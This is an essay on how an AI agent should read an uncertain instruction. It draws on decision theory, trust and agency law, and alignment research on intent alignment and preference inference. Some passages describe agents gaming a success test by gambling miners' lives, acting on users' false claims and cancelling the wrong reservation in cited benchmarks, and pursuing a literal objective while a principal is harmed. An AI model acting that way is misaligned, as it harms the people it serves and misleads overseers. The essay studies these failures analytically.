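The user could have left a more detailed instruction: "Copy every file to the second disk in the locked room tonight, compare the two copies, disconnect both disks and do nothing else until I'm back." This lists steps to carry out instead of a harm to prevent. The agent no longer has to predict whether the old disk will last the weekend, only whether it can complete each step, which it will soon find out.

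So the objection that detailed instructions can relieve the agent of forecasting is largely correct. But the user had to make the forecast instead, judging on Friday that the old disk would survive the copying, that the second disk was sound and that nobody would get into the room. If any of those judgments was wrong, the archive could be lost even if the agent followed every word.

Moving the forecast to the user can be an improvement. The user may remember dropping the disk last year, which the agent can't know. Hansson makes a similar point about engineers, who can often solve safety problems that later users could hardly solve. But he also points out that a designer cannot predict every use and misuse of a product. People climb on the arches of bridges, dive from them and throw things at the ships below. Like the designer, the user on Friday afternoon cannot predict everything that will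 happen, while the agent will still be there on Saturday when the disk starts to report errors.

The user could try to allow for this with conditions, such as "If the disk reports more than fifty new errors, copy everything at once." The agent can follow that rule by counting. But to choose fifty, the user had to forecast, without seeing Saturday's log, that a disk with fewer new errors would probably last until Monday.

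The number of cases to cover also grows quickly. If the right action depends on ten facts that could each turn out either way, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Many would call for the same action, so a good set of rules could be far shorter, but the user would have to work out which combinations to group together. Most people leaving for the weekend would rather write "if it looks risky, move it", which again leaves the forecast to the agent.

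## What counts as obeying when the result is uncertain

If an agent forecasts well but still loses the archive, whether it has disobeyed depends on how we read the instruction. On the result reading, "Keep it safe until Monday" means "bring it about that the archive is safe until Monday", so an agent that loses the archive has not done what the user asked. On the conduct reading, it means "do whatever is best for the archive's safety, given the evidence", so an agent that did this has obeyed even if the archive is lost.

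The readings usually agree because sensible precautions usually work, but luck can make them differ. If the agent ignores a string of disk errors and the disk happens to survive, the agent has obeyed only on the result reading. If the agent copies the files to a sound second disk and lightning destroys both disks, it has obeyed only on the conduct reading.

The best action given the evidence may be one that the agent knows in advance will not produce the best result.

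### The drugs and the miners

In *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, Mason (2013) quotes a case of this kind from the philosopher Frank Jackson (1991). Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which. Jackson thinks it is clear that she should prescribe drug A, even though she knows one of the other drugs would do better.

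*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) discusses a similar case with numbers. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. All ten miners live if the rescuers block the right shaft and drown if they block the wrong one. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only the lowest miner drowns.

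| | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Block shaft A** | 10 saved | 0 saved | 5 saved |
| **Block shaft B** | 0 saved | 10 saved | 5 saved |
| **Block neither** | 9 saved | 9 saved | 9 saved |

Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers should block neither shaft. They found the example in Derek Parfit's draft *What We Together Do* (1988), which credits Donald Regan. Parfit remarks there that the right choice on the evidence in this case is "certain to be objectively wrong", since anyone who knew where the men were could save one more. He also rejects the natural suggestion that we should do whatever is most likely to turn out best. That rule would exclude blocking neither shaft, which has no chance of turning out best.

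Suppose the mine's owner tells an agent, "Save the miners", and the interpreter adds that every life counts equally and nothing else matters. The agent now knows the aim fully, but the aim doesn't select an action. Let p be the probability that the miners are in shaft A. Blocking A saves 10p miners on average, so it beats blocking neither only if

10p > 9

or in other words if p is above 0.9. An agent that has heard tapping from shaft A and is 95% sure should block it, while an agent with no idea where the miners are should leave both shafts open.

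Kolodny and MacFarlane are mainly interested in a logical puzzle. It seems true that if the miners are in A, we ought to block A, and that if they are in B, we ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that we ought to block one of the shafts, which is false. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens, the rule for inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P, is not valid for every "if" sentence. That is a drastic solution, and logicians are still working on the example, which *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) presents as a well-known puzzle.

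Whatever the right logic is, this pattern of reasoning is dangerous in practice. An agent that lists the best action for each possible situation and then chooses from the list will never consider blocking neither shaft, because that isn't the best action in either situation. The same thing could happen with the archive. Suppose the disk develops one of two faults on Saturday, and each fault has its own repair program. The right program recovers everything, but the wrong one wipes the disk. Copying whatever is still readable recovers nine-tenths of the files in both cases. An agent that can't tell which fault it is should probably make the copy.

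These examples don't refute the result reading by themselves. Mason reports that Fred Feldman considered a case structured like Jackson's and held that the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would actually be best. Ordinary speech somewhat supports Feldman. Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine an adviser who knows where the miners are and tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The adviser seems to disagree with them and to be right. Similarly, a user who finds a dead disk on Monday might say, "You should have copied it", even if nothing on Friday suggested a problem.

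Mason thinks we use "ought" and "right" differently depending on what we want to know. If Jill later discovers that the patient's blood type determines which drug is the cure, she may say, because she wants to do better next time, that the right thing would have been to prescribe drug B. The patient can still say that Jill did the right thing in prescribing the safe drug. Both remarks make sense, but only the patient's is about how well Jill did her job. An instruction has to guide an agent before the result is known, and nobody can follow "block the shaft the miners are in" without knowing which shaft that is. This seems a good reason to prefer the conduct reading for instructions, even if Feldman is right about morality.

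The conduct reading also raises the question of whose view of the evidence counts. If it were the agent's own view, however unreasonable, a foolish belief could make an act count as obedience. Parfit rules this out by defining the right act in terms of what the agent has reason to believe, so that unreasonable beliefs can't justify an act. Perfect reasoning would be too high a standard, however. Mason instead uses the standard of a reasonable agent, one who is good enough at estimating probabilities and at seeing what matters in the situation.

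### "See to it that"

"Keep it safe" can be expanded into "See to it that the archive is safe until Monday". Logicians have studied the phrase "sees to it that" for decades, and their analysis shows what the result reading demands. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces the idea to Anselm of Canterbury in about 1100. He thinks Chellas, in 1969, was the first to state explicitly when such sentences are true, and notes that Chellas used the construction only inside commands.

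A common version pictures time as a tree, with a single past and many possible futures branching off from the present. Each choice open to the agent keeps some of these branches and cuts off the rest. The agent sees to it that something is the case if two conditions hold:

1. It is the case on every branch that the agent's choice leaves open.
2. It was not going to be the case whatever the agent chose.

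The first condition is very demanding. Whether the agent copies the archive or leaves the disk alone, the archive is lost on at least one branch, so the agent can't see to it that the archive is safe, even if copying would save it on 99 weekends out of 100. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) makes the general point that agents may be unable to ensure what is ideal, even by combining their choices.

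Someone who defends the result reading by saying that the agent should try is adopting the conduct reading, because trying well means choosing the action with the best prospects. If agents had to follow only instructions whose results they could guarantee, "Keep it safe" would require nothing of anyone.

The miners case is slightly different because the miners' location is already settled. One of the rescuers' choices guarantees that all ten survive, but the rescuers can't tell which. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz distinguishes two senses of "can" for such cases. The rescuers can "effectively" save all the miners, since one of the things they are able to do would save them, but they can't "transparently" do so.

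John Horty, another logician of agency, uses betting puzzles to bring knowledge into the analysis. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) summarises them. In one, a correct bet wins €10, a wrong bet wins nothing, and not betting also pays €10. By results alone, a correct bet is as good as not betting. But an agent that doesn't know which bet is correct has an obvious reason not to bet, and a logic based only on results leaves that reason out.

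### "Safe and productive stock"

In 1830 the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts had to decide whether two trustees had obeyed an instruction to invest safely. According to Dale's *Prudence Perverted* (2011), John McLean died in 1823 and left $50,000 in trust. His widow was to receive the income for life, and Harvard College and the Massachusetts General Hospital would then split the capital equally. His will told the trustees, Jonathan and Francis Amory, to lend the money on good security or invest it in "safe and productive stock", which could be public funds (government debt), bank shares or other stock, using their best judgment.

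The college and the hospital wrote to the Amorys in December 1823 that they considered no investment in trade or manufacturing safe. The Amorys nevertheless put just over half the money into manufacturing companies, just under a third into insurance companies and the rest into a bank. By October 1828 the fund had fallen to $29,450, a loss of about 41%, although it had paid Mrs McLean more than $20,000 in dividends. The college and the hospital wanted the surviving trustee to make up the loss.

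In *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory*, the college and the hospital argued that manufacturing and insurance shares were not safe because the capital was at risk. Justice Putnam replied that bank shares could also lose their whole value, yet McLean himself had listed them as a possible safe investment. This is an argument about what McLean meant by "safe". He can't have meant "free from any chance of loss", because one of his own examples carried that risk.

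Putnam next argues that no investment is safe. Government debt is only as good as the government's credit, which had suffered badly in the last war. Land changes in value, and an owner's title to it may prove defective even after a careful search. "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard", he wrote. If no investment can guarantee the capital, no trustee could carry out an order to guarantee it.

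The court therefore looked at what the trustees had done. Putnam wrote that it could require only that a trustee "conduct himself faithfully and exercise a sound discretion". The trustee should observe how prudent people manage their own money when investing it permanently rather than speculating, and should consider both the probable income and the probable safety of the capital. The Amorys met this standard, and the court affirmed the decree in their favour.

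The result would have been an unreliable test. Putnam notes that shares in one of the manufacturing companies rose by 20% between February 1824 and December 1825, so a court that judged the choice of those shares by its result in 1825 would have praised the Amorys.

Putnam also thought the matter was settled because the probate court had approved the choice of shares in 1824 and nobody had appealed. Dale therefore regards the famous passage about prudence as at best an alternative ground for the decision. The passage still became the origin of what American lawyers call the Prudent Man Rule.

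New York took a stricter view in *King v. Talbot* (1869). Charles King left $15,000 to each of his children, with the interest to pay for their upbringing, and left the choice of investments to his executors' discretion. They bought canal, railroad and bank shares. Judge Woodruff accepted that they had acted in complete good faith but held that they had no right to buy the shares. One of the children could reject the whole investment and claim his $15,000 with interest.

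Woodruff knew the argument that every investment can lose money, and he agreed that trustees were not liable for losses that happened despite their care. But he objected to where the executors had put the money. Once they had bought shares, the money's safety depended on the success of a business and on the skill and honesty of the people running it, and nobody had promised to return it. He thought a prudent person may take that gamble with their own money, but not with a fund meant for children.

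So New York also judged conduct, but it ruled out a whole class of investments in advance, where Putnam in Massachusetts had left the choice to the trustees' judgment. A fixed rule like Woodruff's is easier to follow and enforce, but it can be a poor guide to risk. According to Dale, later work on investment showed that a fund's risk depends on how its holdings move together, so adding a risky asset can make the whole fund safer. American trust law has since largely returned to a flexible standard. A model law of 1994, which 43 jurisdictions had adopted by the time Dale wrote, abolished all bans on particular types of investment.

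### Separate standards for understanding and care

Woodruff distinguished fidelity, the sincere intention to serve the trust's beneficiaries, from prudence in managing the money. The executors had fidelity but lacked prudence. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, makes a related distinction that fits the two kinds of uncertainty more closely. The American Law Institute set out the rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006).

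Under Section 2.02, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words and conduct indicate, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal meant by a word, that meaning counts. If not, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood it in context. This standard addresses doubt about meaning, and an agent who misreads the principal can still have authority if the mistake was reasonable.

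Under Section 8.08, unless the two have agreed otherwise, the agent must carry out the work with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, taking into account any special skills the agent has. This duty applies when the outcome is uncertain, and again it doesn't require success.

An agent can meet either standard and fail the other. A human assistant who knows that the files are confidential interviews and uploads them to a public website fails the first standard, even if the upload works perfectly. An assistant who correctly understands that the user is worried about losing the files, but copies them to a disk that has been giving errors all week, fails the second.

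The Restatement does not treat computer programs as legal agents, so these sections would apply to a person or company using an AI system, not to the system itself. They are still a useful model for judging the system, because the standard in both is what an agent could reasonably have understood or done at the time. Section 8.08 can be quite demanding of an AI system, since a program that can test a disk in seconds has little excuse for not testing it.

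### How much risk the principal accepts

An agent may know which harm the user fears and how likely it is, but not how much effort or money to spend on making it less likely. That depends on the user's risk tolerance, which is how large a chance of harm they would accept rather than have the agent spend more to reduce it. Risk tolerance matters only because the result is uncertain, but it is part of what the user wants, so the interpreter could report it and the forecaster could not.

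For example, suppose the agent has already copied the archive to a second disk in the same locked room and thinks there is still a 2% chance of losing both disks by Monday. For $300, a courier will take an encrypted third copy to a vault tonight, which would cut the chance of losing everything to 1%. If V is what losing the archive would cost the user, in dollars, the courier is worth paying on average if

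(0.02 − 0.01) × V > 300

which means that V has to be more than $30,000. If the user could repeat the interviews for $10,000, the agent would be spending $300 to avoid an average loss of $100. If repeating them would cost $100,000, it would be avoiding an average loss of $1,000, and the courier would be a bargain.

"Halve the risk" is therefore a poor guide. If the initial chance of loss were 0.02%, the courier would still halve it, but V would have to be more than $3 million to justify the same $300.

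An agent that knew the future would not have this problem. If it knew that both disks would be destroyed and the vault copy would survive, it would only need to know whether the archive was worth more than $300 to the user. If it knew that at least one disk would survive, it could save the money.

Even knowing V may not be enough, because the calculation assumes that the user cares only about average losses. Many people don't, which is why they buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. A student who would lose $20,000 and a year's work might reasonably pay $300 to avoid an average loss of $200. In one of Horty's puzzles, a correct bet wins €10, a wrong bet wins nothing, and not betting pays €5. If the chance of betting correctly is one half, betting and not betting both pay €5 on average, so an agent choosing for somebody else has to know how that person feels about risk.

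So an agent can't choose well from a ranking of results alone. Kolodny and MacFarlane, drawing on a point by Allan Gibbard, illustrate this with a driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through would very probably turn out best, but the driver still ought to slow down. If the hazard were a mud puddle, the probabilities and the ranking would be the same, but the driver might reasonably keep going because the worst result wouldn't be as bad. An agent told to "keep it safe" can tell that a safe archive is better than a lost one, but not how much better.

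A principal's past choices can be evidence of what they would do in the agent's place. Putnam thought it mattered that McLean had put nearly half his property into manufacturing shares within a few years of his death, because the trustees could reasonably ask what he would have done. But Putnam set a limit. If McLean had been a lucky gambler, the trustees would still not have been justified in buying lottery tickets. In the archive case, the agent might check whether the user normally pays for backups.

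When there is no such evidence, the agent can at least remove the risks it can avoid without giving anything up. Dale makes a similar distinction for investors, who can expect higher returns for accepting some kinds of risk but get nothing for the extra risk of owning too few different shares. Even an investor who is comfortable with risk has no reason to keep that extra risk, which can be reduced by spreading the money. If the locked room has a free socket with surge protection, the agent doesn't need to know the user's attitude to risk before plugging the disk into it.

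Some of the risk may also fall on other people. The user can choose to risk their own research, but a leaked copy would harm the people in the interviews. Mason suggests that when risks fall disproportionately on one person or group, it may be better to choose the action whose worst result is least bad than the one with the best average result. A user's willingness to lose files therefore doesn't justify carelessness about exposing them.

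### Whether judging conduct excuses bad results

Critics could object that the conduct reading excuses agents too easily. A well-documented attempt to protect the archive doesn't give the user what they wanted if the archive is lost, and almost any failure can be made to look reasonable afterwards.

Honesty alone isn't enough under the conduct reading. King's executors were honest and still had to make good the investment. Woodruff held that a trustee has a duty to find out what prudence requires, so ignorance is no defence if the trustee could have learned better. Similarly, an agent that never read the disk's error log isn't excused by not knowing about the errors. Some agents that would be praised under the result reading are also at fault under the conduct reading, such as the one that ignored the errors and was lucky.

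Judging by results can also encourage worse conduct. Suppose an agent in the mine counts as successful only if all ten miners survive. If it blocks neither shaft, one miner will die and it will fail. If it blocks a shaft at random, it will succeed half the time. An agent trying to pass this test would therefore risk all ten lives rather than accept the loss of one. Scoring it by the number of miners saved would be better, but in a single rescue, an agent that gambled and got lucky would still score ten, while a sensible agent would score nine.

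Results are still good evidence about conduct. Suppose careful agents lose an archive on 1% of weekends and careless agents on 10%, and that half of all agents are careless. Of 200 agents, we would expect 11 to lose an archive on a given weekend, 10 of them careless. A user who finds the archive gone would be right to suspect carelessness, though one of the 11 would have done nothing wrong.

Users can also be compensated without anyone deciding that the agent disobeyed. Putnam worried that no prudent person would agree to be a trustee if trustees had to pay for losses that were not their fault. The argument is strong when the trustee is somebody's brother or cousin, as the Amorys were to Mrs McLean. It is weaker when the agent is a commercial AI system, because the company selling it can spread the cost of occasional losses over all its customers. A company could reasonably promise to pay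 for every lost archive, even when its system had made no mistake.

The objection is strongest where the principal can't see what the agent did. On Monday the user can tell at once whether the disk works, but to judge the agent's conduct, the user needs a record of what the agent knew on Friday, what it checked and what else it could have done. Without one, the user may have to judge by the result.

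## Clear instructions built on a false forecast

Suppose the user had typed one more sentence on Friday: "Keep it safe until Monday. Move everything to the blue disk, which is new, and wipe the old one." The agent knows which disk is blue and that the user is worried about losing the files. It then reads the blue disk's internal log and finds that the disk has run for 40,000 hours and has started reporting errors.

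This instruction is clear, and the interpreter could only confirm that the user meant the blue disk. The agent also has a good idea of what will happen if it obeys. But the user based the instruction on a mistaken forecast.

### Petrol, a diamond and a disk

In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. If he does drink it, his wish for gin explains why, just as it would if the bottle held gin. But it would be very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has one.

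Williams takes the more natural view that a desire gives somebody no reason to act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong that the act would satisfy it. The man's case fits either condition, depending on how we describe what he wants. He wants to drink what is in this bottle, but only because he falsely believes it is gin. He also wants gin, and that desire doesn't depend on a false belief, but drinking from this bottle won't satisfy it.

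Both descriptions are true, which makes it hard to help the man. If a bartender asked him "Do you want what's in this bottle?", he would sincerely say yes, and the bartender would pour him a glass of petrol.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal about what a very powerful AI should aim for, describes a similar case that involves a request. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which he wants box B. He argues that giving Fred box A would not really help him, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

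Each case contains three things that an agent could try to serve. (Williams's man doesn't ask anybody for anything, so the table gives him a bartender.)

| | What the principal said | What it was for | What the principal expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The bottle** | "Pour me a glass from that bottle" | A gin and tonic | The bottle contains gin |
| **The boxes** | "Give me box A" | A diamond | The diamond is in box A |
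| **The archive** | "Move everything to the blue disk and wipe the old one" | Not losing the files | The blue disk is new and will last |

When the principal's expectation is true, the agent can usually achieve the purpose by doing what the principal said, so it doesn't need to tell the three apart. When the expectation is false, the agent may have to choose between following the instruction and achieving its purpose.

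### Telling the principal first

An agent that follows only the words of an instruction will pour the petrol. If it instead serves only the purpose, it will keep the files on the old disk without telling the user, who will be grateful on Monday if the agent has understood that purpose correctly. But perhaps the user has to return the disk to its owner on Monday morning and wanted it wiped so that nobody there could read the interviews. In that case, the agent would have kept the files from being lost but let strangers see them.

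The agent could also try to make the expectation true. Yudkowsky's list of ways to help Fred includes quietly moving the diamond into box A, so that Fred gets what he asked for, what he wanted and what he expected. But this leaves Fred with too much faith in his guesses, and an agent can't turn a worn disk into a new one. Yudkowsky also mentions letting Fred open the wrong box so that he learns to choose more carefully. That might be good for Fred, but it would be harsh when somebody's only copy of their research is at stake.

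The best first step is usually to tell the user the fact. The agent could write, "The blue disk has run for 40,000 hours and is reporting errors. Do you still want me to wipe the old one?" The user can then correct the agent if it has misjudged the purpose, and may know if the log is wrong. If the user repeats the instruction after reading the message, the new instruction no longer depends on the false belief. The message has to state the disk's condition because a user who still thinks the disk is new would answer yes to the question alone.

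The user may not reply before the agent has to act. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a standard that helps here. An agent may act if every claim behind the instruction meets at least one of three conditions:

- The agent has seen evidence that settles the claim in favour of acting.
- The user has answered a question about the claim, or has authorised the action despite the doubt.
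- The agent tells the user about the problem while it can still undo the action.

Copying the files to the blue disk, leaving the old disk alone and explaining why would meet the third condition, as long as the old disk can survive the copying. The user could still order the wipe on Monday. Wiping the old disk on Friday night would meet none of the conditions.

An agent that corrects its principal's beliefs also needs to know where to stop. Williams thinks that a fact somebody doesn't know can give them a reason to act only if its relevance is fairly close and immediate. If it is more remote, we say only that they would have a reason if they knew. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at guessing what others would agree to and too inclined to interfere in their lives. If the friend has heard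 the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that.

Correcting a belief is also different from replacing an aim. In a Henry James story that Williams discusses, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His refusal doesn't rest on a factual mistake, so his family have no false belief to correct. An agent that overruled a principal like Owen would not be serving the principal's purpose.

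Yudkowsky doesn't think a warning is always enough. He imagines a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous, but grants it after Fred indignantly orders it to stop arguing. He sees little moral difference between this and murder. In the archive case, it seems right to warn the user and then obey, since the user is entitled to risk their own research, but that argument is much weaker when the mistake could kill somebody.

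### How AI agents respond to mistaken users

Programmers call a request like Fred's an "XY problem". Somebody asks for help with X, their attempted solution, when they need Y. For example, a driver might ask for a louder car stereo when the trouble is a rattling engine.

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents handle this. It takes six existing benchmarks and adds a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task, such as a traveller's belief that upgrading to business class will solve the problem. Users present these as suggestions, not orders, so the task and its correct solution stay the same.

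Scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. On a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 67.4% to 36.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 dropped only from 67.9% to 61.7%. In the customer-service tests, Wu and colleagues had told the simulated users to accept the agent's guidance if the agent objected, so the agents could have solved the problem by speaking up. Scores still fell by 11% to 37%. They fell further when the users wanted a detailed explanation before agreeing to a better solution. A general instruction to look out for XY problems helped only partly.

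Real users make such suggestions unprompted. People who report software bugs often guess at the cause, and *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of hallucination in agents, notes that wrong guesses frequently mislead agents trying to fix the bugs.

Agents do better when the user states the expectation as a fact the agent can check against a record. Zhao and colleagues gave agents requests like "delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty" and made the folder's record show one item. The 27 agents that reliably acted when such claims were true went ahead an average of 28% of the time when the claim was false, compared with 67% when the user only asked for the deletion. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, never acted on a false claim.

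This suggests that the user's words "which is new" are useful, because they give the agent something to compare with the log. But a stated belief can also falsely reassure an agent. In another test, a search returned one flight reservation under a name but reported that there were two. Eighteen agents reliably acted when only one reservation existed. When there were two, these agents cancelled the one they could see, or took the equivalent step in similar tasks, in 65% of runs, and in 78% when the user added that there was only one.

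### What would have saved Midas

King Midas's wish is probably the best-known wish that went wrong. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the god Bacchus offers Midas a gift of his choice, and Midas asks that whatever his body touches turn to gold. Bacchus grants the wish, though he is sorry that Midas did not ask for something better. Midas goes away delighted and tries out his power on a twig, a stone and an apple. When he sits down to eat, the bread hardens in his hand and the wine turns to liquid gold in his mouth.

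Stuart Russell uses the story of Midas to illustrate the danger of giving a machine a wrongly specified objective. On this reading, Midas got exactly what he specified, but his objective left out other things he cared about, such as being able to eat. In Ovid, however, the words seem to express just what Midas wanted at the time. He failed to foresee that his wish would also turn his food to gold.

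A question about consequences would have helped Midas much more than a question about what he meant. Suppose Bacchus had asked, "When you say whatever you touch, do you mean everything?" Midas would probably have said yes. He was still delighted after turning an apple to gold, so he had no narrower meaning in mind. But to answer "What will you eat tomorrow?" he would have had to make the forecast he had missed.

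"Do you want your bread to turn to gold?" is a harder case. It is phrased as a clarifying question, and Midas may not have had any view about bread. But it would have worked because it mentioned a consequence he had overlooked, and Bacchus could have achieved the same by telling him that his bread would turn to gold.

Ovid's reading therefore explains Midas's mistake better, but Russell's explains why such a mistake would be dangerous with a machine. Suppose a machine's only objective were to turn whatever Midas touches to gold. It could carry on even after correctly predicting that he would starve, because his survival is not part of its objective. In Ovid, Midas begs for release and Bacchus tells him how to wash the power away in a river. The machine would have no reason to help him undo the wish, or to warhim before granting it. A correct forecast protects the principal only if the agent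 treats the instruction as evidence of what the principal wants.

### Trying to do what the principal wants

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano defines an AI system A as aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This definition avoids making the instruction the whole objective. Christiano called this property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP.

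The definition concerns what the system is trying to do, not how much it knows. Christiano compares the system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee one without realising that H would mind. None of these mistakes makes the assistant misaligned. If the assistant buys apples believing that H likes them, but H prefers oranges, the assistant was still trying to do what H wanted.

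This helps us work out what went wrong. If an agent loses the archive, we can first ask whether it was trying to help, then what it got wrong. More information would help an agent that uploaded the interviews because it misread "safe", or one that trusted a bad disk. But it might only make an agent with other aims better at pursuing them. Christiano also argues that errors of knowledge are less urgent than errors of motive and probably need quite different techniques. He accepts that a broader definition would be defensible.

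But the definition groups errors about what the user wants with errors about the world. Someone who hears that an aligned agent lost the files still doesn't know whether it should have asked the user a question or tested the disk. Christiano says an aligned system should decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice matters, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be, though it may misjudge that too.

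The definition is also unclear about whether "what the principal wants" includes wants that depend on a false belief. One agent hands Fred box A because he asked for it, and another hands him box B because he wants the diamond. Both could truthfully say that they were trying to do what Fred wanted. Christiano calls "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying" and counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

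### Why behaviour does not show what somebody wants

An agent that can't ask the user anything has to work out what the user wants by watching. But a user acting on a false forecast can look exactly like one who wanted the result.

Fred's choice shows this with very little mathematics. Let p be the probability Fred gives to the diamond being in box A, and let v be how much he values having it. Box A is then worth pv to him and box B is worth (1 − p)v, so the difference is

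(2p − 1)v

If p is 0.9 and v is 1, the difference is 0.8 and Fred picks box A. If p is 0.1 and v is −1, the difference is also 0.8, but now Fred dislikes diamonds, thinks this one is probably in box B, and picks box A to avoid it. If p is 0.6 and v is 4, the difference is still 0.8, because Fred is much less sure than in the first case but wants the diamond more. An observer who measured exactly how strongly Fred prefers box A could not tell these three cases apart.

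In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them but eat them because she believes they are healthier. An assistant should cook more vegetables if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she doesn't.

Mistaking something people choose as a means for something they want in itself can do serious damage. AI developers often use people's choices to estimate a reward function, a rule that scores situations, and then train systems on it. Marklund and colleagues show that a standard way of estimating the function can give a means the value of the end that people expect it to bring.

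In their example, an agent has to pass through an intermediate state with a reward of -1 to reach a goal with a large reward, and then has a long wait before it can try again. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the wait averages 100 steps. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or nearly 1 per step. Now suppose the estimated reward for the intermediate state is wrongly 5. By that estimate, staying there earns 5 per step, while continuing to pursue the goal earns only about 1. The agent will therefore stay there, actually losing 1 on every step and never reaching the goal, which is the worst any policy could do.

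Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their simple example, but they expect similar problems wherever a valuable result is rare and a step towards it is easy to repeat. An agent that has learned to value copying for its own sake might keep reading a failing disk until the disk stops working.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

More observation would not necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and errors, including the effects of false beliefs. If π is the person's behaviour in every possible situation, then

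p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if an observer knows a person's policy π perfectly, every reward function is consistent with π under some planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces π whatever the person wants.

When many explanations fit the evidence, people often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, three very bad explanations do extremely well:

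- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- At every moment, the person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds.
- At every moment, the person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and fails.

Each of these adds only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour. A believable explanation needs more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what somebody will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the believable explanation is probably longer than the bad ones, although their argument for this part is informal.

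They also show that if a reward and a planner together produce somebody's behaviour, so do the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two descriptions have nearly the same length in any programming language where reversing something is a short operation. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to work out even whether the person wants a thing or wants to avoid it.

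The result still allows for people to know what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and that their judgments often agree. They infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that people could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. An AI system would need some of these assumptions too.

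Simple cases suggest that this can work. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) wrote a program that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together from movements on a small grid. The program drew the same kinds of conclusions as human judges. A few actions were often not enough to identify one set of preferences, and the human judges recognised this by offering several explanations.

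Even a direct answer from the user depends on an assumption of this kind. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, typing "I thought the blue disk was new" is also behaviour, and the agent has to assume that the user is being honest. That is usually safe to assume, and the answer then explains the instruction better than weeks of watching the user handle disks would.

### Working out what somebody expects

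If you know what someone wants, you can infer what they believe from their mistakes. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method based on this idea. It first uses a person's attempts at tasks with known goals to estimate how they think the system responds. It can then use that estimate to interpret what the person does when the goal is unknown.

The method assumes that people act sensibly given their own picture of the world. In situation s, the probability that a person takes action a is

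P(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

where the sum runs over all available actions a′, and Q is how good an action looks if the world works as the person imagines. The program searches for the imagined world that makes the person's actual moves most likely. One known goal is not enough, because an observer could explain any move at all by supposing that the person expected it to lead straight to that goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several goals.

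They tested the method on twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine possible landing sites. After some practice, each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in an order that varied between people. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their moves made more sense in an imagined version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one.

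When a player pressed a key, the program used this finding to work out where the spacecraft would have gone in the slower game, then chose the real action that came closest to producing that movement. Players with this help landed successfully much more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed much less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001).

The players' ratings fit the distinction between an instruction and its purpose. The program had often replaced the literal keypress, but the players felt that it did more of what they intended. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, a change that was not statistically significant.

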